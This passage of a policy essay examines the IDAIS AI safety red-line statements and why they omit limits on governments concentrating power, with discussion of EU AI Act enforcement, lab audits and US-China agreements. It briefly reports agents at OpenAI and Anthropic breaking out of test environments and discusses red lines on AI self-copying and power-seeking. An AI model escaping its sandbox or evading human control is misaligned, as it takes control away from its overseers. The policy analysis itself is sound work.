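| Developers | Who counts as a validated user | Independent audits, a legal compact on release, privacy safeguards for users | Criteria for vetting, appeal for people they turn away |
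| Auditors and experts | Whether a safety case is good enough | Varied funding for research on verification | Rules on conflicts of interest |
| International body | Which countries may sell AI abroad | None | Membership, voting, a way to challenge an audit |

Nearly all the limits concern safety. The international auditors would check that a country's rules prevent models from crossing red lines, but the signatories did not ask them to check that the government applies the rules fairly. A government could refuse to register any model that an opposition party wanted to use and still pass the audit, because its rules would be at least as strict as the standard. This would be harder if governments had to publish each refusal with reasons and refusals could be challenged in court. Neither change would weaken the red lines, since a court could hear the dangerous technical details in private.

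The London signatories wanted to limit one government activity, research on biological defence, so that it would not advance offensive abilities as a by-product. But they set no limits on what authorities could do with their early access to models that might help with biological weapons.

### What exists in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in setting up enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or even withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that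 could mean more than €9 billion. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. Europe already makes market access depend on safety rules, but it judges each developer, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted auditors to judge whole countries.

Developers of the most advanced models also have to address specific dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights among them. The Beijing red lines do not cover threats to fundamental rights. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and people who work with developers can report violations confidentially. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's courts, which the IDAIS signatories did not mention.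 But the Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

The office is short of staff. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign its code of practice and ask the others for more information. This may save the office work, but critics worried about regulatory capture would object that companies get lighter treatment by signing a code they helped write.

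The first big case may test whether the rules apply inside laboratories. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke out of test environments, but had not opened them. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts question whether it applies. The Venice proposals would leave less of a gap, because states could demand an approved safety case before further training.

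Independent audits happen mainly when companies invite them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These arrangements give evaluators something like the access that the Venice signatories wanted. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no law obliges the companies to continue. Because METR works with both companies, one small organisation also has a great deal of influence over what the public learns about frontier AI.

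Concordia AI found that 22 companies in China had made a set of voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing and data security by July 2025, but that their published accounts of how they apply these commitments were rather generic. That month, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan that supports shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, similar to those the Venice signatories had proposed. The central government did not issue the plan directly, and Concordia AI found no clear way of carrying it out.

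No international body can yet audit a country's AI rules or close a market. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a Scientific Panel, and ICT4Peace (2026) welcomes them for giving every state a seat and a shared base of evidence. Twenty-nine countries, including China and Russia, signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. No major Western economy joined, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to another network, which is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Its members could use one another's test results, but these would not help China or the United States check the other's claims about an undeclared training run.

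## How wide the agreement is and why it stops where it does

Someone who signs an IDAIS statement accepts the whole text, but does not commit their university, company or government. The signatures are also weak evidence of how many colleagues agree, because the organisers choose whom to invite, and researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated have little reason to come. If a country had 1,000 senior AI researchers and only 50 of them feared losing control of AI, the organisers could invite 15 of those 50 and get the same list of names as they might if 900 did.

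The signatures are better evidence that the fear of AI escaping human control crosses a political divide. A few senior scientists from each side are enough to show that this fear is not limited to the West.

Some signatories are also close to their governments. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, is unlikely to sign a text that Beijing strongly opposes, so her signature suggests that the Chinese leadership can at least tolerate the red lines. For the same reason, the statements might omit a warning that Beijing would dislike, even if every scientist present believed it.

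### How the Chinese signatories influence policy

The best account of these connections is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. It examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The paper singles out Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi as the association's builders, and all four have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

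In China, according to Singer and colleagues, academics are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. In 2021, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue called for AI to remain under human control. Xi Jinping has sent Yao a public letter of praise. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, academics like these began to want a Chinese one. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea, which the American physicist Max Tegmark had raised. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to lead the institute, and the government avoided choosing between them by backing a network of existing institutions.

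The wording of a document that the association handed out at its launch in Paris suggests that the IDAIS texts had some influence. The document calls for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and the Beijing signatories had asked for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer, since it uses the word for distribution (分发) rather than proliferation. The document also calls for scientific agreement on red lines, and its English version calls for early-warning thresholds, a term from the Venice statement. These similarities are firmer evidence of influence than the founders' own remarks. But Xue's and Yao's institutes hosted the launch, so the similarities may show only that the signatories brought their own wording to an association with government support.

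Singer and colleagues see limits to this influence. In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association represented China abroad and did not test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the priority at home. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but reverses the order in Chinese. University presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals.

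Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can cross borders when they complement national interests. A government has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, so a red line against it can spread this way. A limit on how officials use AI that they do control is much less likely to spread. Singer and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety checks that were mainly about politically sensitive content. Chinese officials would therefore have to accept limits on a kind of control that they already use AI rules to maintain.

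### Other joint texts

Other groups, some including the same people, have written texts on the same dangers since 2023. If the IDAIS signatories left out human power because of something specific to their meetings, the other texts might include it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, drew more than 200 prominent signatories, many with no connection to Washington or Beijing. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, and governments have not done so. The call does not include a list of red lines, but it mentions dangers such as engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and "systematic human rights violations". The last comes closest to power concentration, because governments commit most such violations, but the call does not mention who might commit them.

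*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue helped to plan, sets out what researchers should study. It treats red lines as technical thresholds that still need research and explicitly excludes research on policy, so it does not address who should hold power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is still a technical agenda, but it gives more weight to the resilience of society when prevention fails, which is now one of its four main areas rather than a subtopic. Its contributors are also more worried about systems that undermine human control, which they call a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

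The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chairs, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The last group covers jobs and human autonomy. The first edition, in January 2025, had a section on market concentration, but that section was mainly about the danger of many users depending on a few models with the same faults.

China's government published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting. It calls for AI to always stay under human control and for countries to cooperate against terrorists and criminals who misuse it. One clause opposes using superiority in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems or social order. Because the clause protects states from one another, a foreign power that used chatbots to mislead Kenyan voters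 would violate it, but Kenya's own government would not if it did the same.

A less noticed clause calls for clear limits on the responsibilities and powers of those involved with AI (明确人工智能相关主体的责任和权力边界) and respect for the lawful rights of every group. The clause could in principle restrain a ministry as well as a company. But the government's own laws would set the limits, and the initiative provides no outside standard for judging them.

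The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), issued by the hosts in Shanghai, does call for urgent action on "unfair distribution of power", so that poorer countries can benefit equally from AI. As in the 2023 initiative, the unfairness it describes is between countries. The statement also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. A chair's statement does not need the consent of everyone present, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a list of signatures.

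One treaty does deal with power inside countries. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to ensure that AI does not undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. The European Union, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign, but China has not signed it. The convention lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, an exemption that would probably cover many of the police and military systems a leader would need to seize power.

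| Text | Who stands behind it | The Beijing red lines | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | More than 200 prominent people | Asks for red lines but lists none | No, though human rights violations appear |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 (Tegmark and colleagues) | Researchers from 11 countries | Thresholds to research | Outside its scope |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Research on the same dangers, with no list of bans | Not in its executive summary |
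| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Experts, with a panel that governments nominated | Evidence on most of the dangers, with no bans | No section of its own |
| Global AI Governance Initiative 2023 | China's government | Only a general demand for human control | Between countries only |
| Paris document of China's safety association, 2025 | Chinese institutions | Asks for red lines but lists none | No |
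| World AI Conference statement 2026 | The conference chair | Only a general demand for human control | Between countries only |
| Council of Europe convention 2024 | Mostly European states, with the US | No | Yes, with an exemption for national security |

The Beijing list is therefore unusual in setting particular prohibitions, since most of the later texts mention red lines or human control without committing anyone to any. Its omission of human power is much more common. Only the convention deals with that subject directly, and the states that negotiated it, most of them democracies, still exempted the activities they consider most sensitive.

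### What the two governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly ruled out a use of AI. Their statement resembles a red line because it makes no exception for potential benefits, but it limits where governments may use AI systems rather than what the systems can do.

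The next steps came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, when both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American announcement uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Donald Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue". Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so an American reader might wrongly assume that the talks are only about future systems. Neither announcement defines an incident. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adds only that the next round would be in November.

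In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each side alert the other directly. Both ideas are close to what the Venice signatories had asked for, although nothing in the announcements links them to that request. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

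Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. "Involved" might mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approves a plan once and the system then chooses its targets for a week.

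None of these agreements limits how much power one person may have. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a pledge to keep a human in control of that decision still allows one person to make it. The Shenzhen pledge also allows one person to hold such power, since a general who sent obedient drones to surround a parliament would satisfy its call for human involvement.

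Washington also opposes a wider agreement. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the head of the American delegation said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, although the United States signed the summit's statement. The American government seems willing to make bilateral promises and join loosely worded declarations, but not to let an international body judge its AI policy.

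### What participants write under their own names

Several people behind the joint texts have written plainly elsewhere about the power AI could give some people over others. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Bengio published an essay on his website, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that even if researchers learned to control a superintelligent system, the world would still lack political institutions to stop people from using it against others, for example to destroy democracy. He wrote that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse such power at the expense of the common good. The IDAIS texts are mostly about the technical problem of control.

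Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, contributed to both Singapore texts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, warns that fear of misuse could lead governments to impose heavy surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few, which might end in a lasting totalitarian regime. It adds that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness such as the dictator's death, but an AI system does not die and could give a regime much more continuity. The argument applies directly to the licensing and restricted access that the London signatories later proposed.

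Tegmark, another planner of the Singapore texts, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about power concentration. A small team inside a technology company secretly builds a very capable AI and keeps it under tight control throughout. They use it to earn money online, then to run a media empire, then to influence elections, and they end up governing the world. This may happen when no one restrains the owners of AI. Later in the book, Tegmark describes a future in which people use a permanent surveillance state to stop all AI research, which may happen when the restraint has no limits.

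These essays show that some of the people involved knew about the problem and took it seriously, but not whether they raised it in the meetings and lost the argument or decided not to raise it.

### Why the statements leave out human power

#### The founders chose dangers that threaten everyone

The most direct evidence for this explanation comes from the first Singapore text, whose planners included three of the four IDAIS founders. Tegmark and colleagues write that rivals can still cooperate in "areas of mutual interest", as Boeing and Airbus do when they share information about aviation safety. They reason that no country or company benefits when AI causes an accident or enables criminals. Singer and colleagues report that Fu Ying made a similar appeal in February 2025, urging the great powers to make room for cooperation on catastrophic risks. The Venice signatories also wanted to keep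 safety separate from geostrategic competition.

In a simple example, two rival countries are each deciding whether to let AI systems improve themselves without supervision. Going ahead would gain a country 5 units of advantage but add a 10% chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 100 units. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain, so each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. A leader who believes the added chance is only 3% expects to lose 3, so he goes ahead. Scientists can change his decision by convincing him that the chance is above 5%.

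Another leader is deciding whether to use AI to make himself impossible to remove. He also gains 5, but the harm falls on his citizens, so however great it is, he has no selfish reason to stop. No fact about AI that scientists could give him would change his mind. Leaders would keep an agreement on the first danger partly out of self-interest, but an agreement on the second would need someone able to overrule them.

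The explanation does not fit the whole Beijing list. Some states would lose a real advantage by giving up autonomous cyber weapons or AI help with warhead design, but the signatories included both. By 2026 in London, though, they were writing mainly about attackers outside government, whom every government fears, and that shift fits the explanation well.

#### Naming human power would accuse someone's government or employer

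Scientists from Beijing, Washington and Silicon Valley could all see a red line on power concentration as an accusation against people they depend on. The problem is greater in China, where criticizing the leadership can have far worse consequences than losing a grant. The table fits this explanation, since the Chinese government's texts mention unfair power only in relations between countries. The milder Chinese version of the Ditchley sentence on institutions fits it too. Sovereignty is a related obstacle. The Global AI Governance Initiative gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its social system, but a rule protecting elections would have to favor some social systems over others.

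But the topic was not forbidden. In the month of the Ditchley meeting, Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others in writing *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The paper warned that AI could enable mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, especially "in the hands of a few powerful actors". That phrase names nobody, which is probably why it could be included. A red line is different because an inspector would eventually have to apply it to a named government.

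Western caution deserves as much weight as Chinese caution. The countries that negotiated the Council of Europe convention did not need to protect the Chinese Communist Party, yet they exempted their own security services. The *Global Call* does not mention power concentration either, though its signatories included former heads of state and many people with no Chinese ties. Pressure from employers explains less, because few signatories work for AI companies. Tact towards governments, among Western as well as Chinese signatories, is therefore a plausible reason for leaving out a rule on domestic power.

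Drafting by consensus could produce the same result without government pressure. If each of the Beijing statement's 24 signatories had an independent 5% chance of refusing to sign because of a particular sentence, the chance that nobody refused would be about 29% (0.95 to the power of 24). Drafters who want every name will therefore cut many sentences that nearly everyone likes. In practice, some people have more influence than others, because organisers can do without an obscure name more easily than a famous one. Some participants also leave their names off.

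#### Most signatories are computer scientists

Computer scientists know how to test whether a model can copy itself but have no special knowledge of coups. That is probably one reason all the red lines are about what a system does or can do. Tegmark and colleagues explicitly limited their text to technical research and warned that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

However, this is the weakest of the three explanations for the silence. The computer scientists Bengio and Hendrycks and the physicist Tegmark have all written about human power. The signatories also include lawyers, former officials and public policy scholars, who would be the most likely to raise it. More of them signed in Venice than in Beijing, and the Venice statement included accountability inside companies and a public duty for engineers, so the mix of signatories may have had some effect. But the Venice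 statement contained no warning about governments.

The best-supported explanation for where the agreement stops is that participants chose dangers all governments share. People involved in the dialogues said this was their method. Reluctance to accuse governments probably explains why a passing warning at Ditchley never became a proposal. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a danger that one government would take as an accusation is not one that all governments share.

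### The case for a narrow agreement

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could be stable when its citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens endorse the same basic political principles, each for reasons found within their own worldview. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, might both defend freedom of conscience without settling whose worldview is true.

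Rawls distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as neither side is strong enough to break it. His example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration if it had become dominant. The test is whether people would still support the agreement if the balance of power shifted in their favour.

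The red line on unapproved copying has a good chance of passing that test. A party official might support it for fear of disorder, a philosopher for fear of human extinction, and a company's lawyer for fear of lawsuits. If China or the United States moved far ahead in AI, the leading country would have even more to lose from a system it could not stop. The red line on cyberattacks would probably fail, because the country with the best autonomous weapons would be giving up the most.

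Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defended a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species when some think God made it, others think it might yield a medicine, and others think it matters in itself. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never agree to protect it. Sunstein also thought that leaving the reasons unstated shows respect, because nobody has to watch a group reject their deepest beliefs, and leaves people room to change their minds.

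The IDAIS signatories disagree about open-source models. Fu Ying argued in 2025 that these models are safer in some respects because outsiders can find their faults. Singer and colleagues read this as a direct challenge to Bengio, who has warned about releasing powerful models openly. Fu and Bengio had both signed the Beijing red lines the year before. If that meeting had tried to settle openness first, it might have ended without a statement.

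There are also historical reasons to accept a narrow text. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention without agreeing about elections, courts or who should rule. The Soviet government secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards, but the convention's weakness was its lack of inspections, and a clause on democracy would not have fixed that.

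### What a narrow agreement can hide

Rawls and Sunstein help the signatories less than they first appear to. Rawls's consensus was about how a state may use power over its citizens, and about citizens' rights to vote, speak and hold office. The IDAIS signatories agreed on red lines for AI and did not address these questions. A Rawlsian could accept the red lines as a truce on one danger but would not call them an overlapping consensus on anything Rawls thought basic.

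Questions that Sunstein's judges leave open will come back to court in later cases, but the IDAIS signatories have no such court. They called the Beijing list open to additions, but two years and three meetings later they had not added a line about human power. Delay also does more harm here than in most disputes, because people who lose the power to replace their rulers cannot take up the question again.

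Sunstein also recognised the opposite kind of agreement, which he called incompletely specified, where people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it means in practice. The ban on systems that "unduly" increase their power is an example, as is the phrase "human control". A Chinese minister and a Canadian scientist can both endorse human control while one means control by the state and the other control by the people the state governs. The shared wording hides their disagreement, so each can believe the other has conceded.

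The omission matters more because the signatories want to do more than restrain machines. They also want governments to register, approve and shut down models. Giving governments those powers with few limits on their use means taking a side in the dispute about human power, even if the drafters meant to avoid it.

A defender could reply that other texts can supply the limits. A democracy could enforce the Beijing red lines under the Council of Europe convention and its own constitution, so the omission would do little harm there. It leaves people most exposed in countries where no constitution effectively binds the government, and the signatories cannot change that. But waiting until every government is accountable before agreeing that AI systems must not copy themselves without human approval would leave everyone exposed to a danger that scientists on both sides fear.

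Sunstein's method suggests a further step of leaving the theory aside and looking for a particular case on which everyone agrees. One candidate might be that a government should not shut down a safe model because an opposition party uses it. Scientists from a country with legal opposition parties could sign that easily, but a signatory from a one-party state would have difficulty with even the words "opposition party". On this subject, then, people disagree about the cases as well as the theory.
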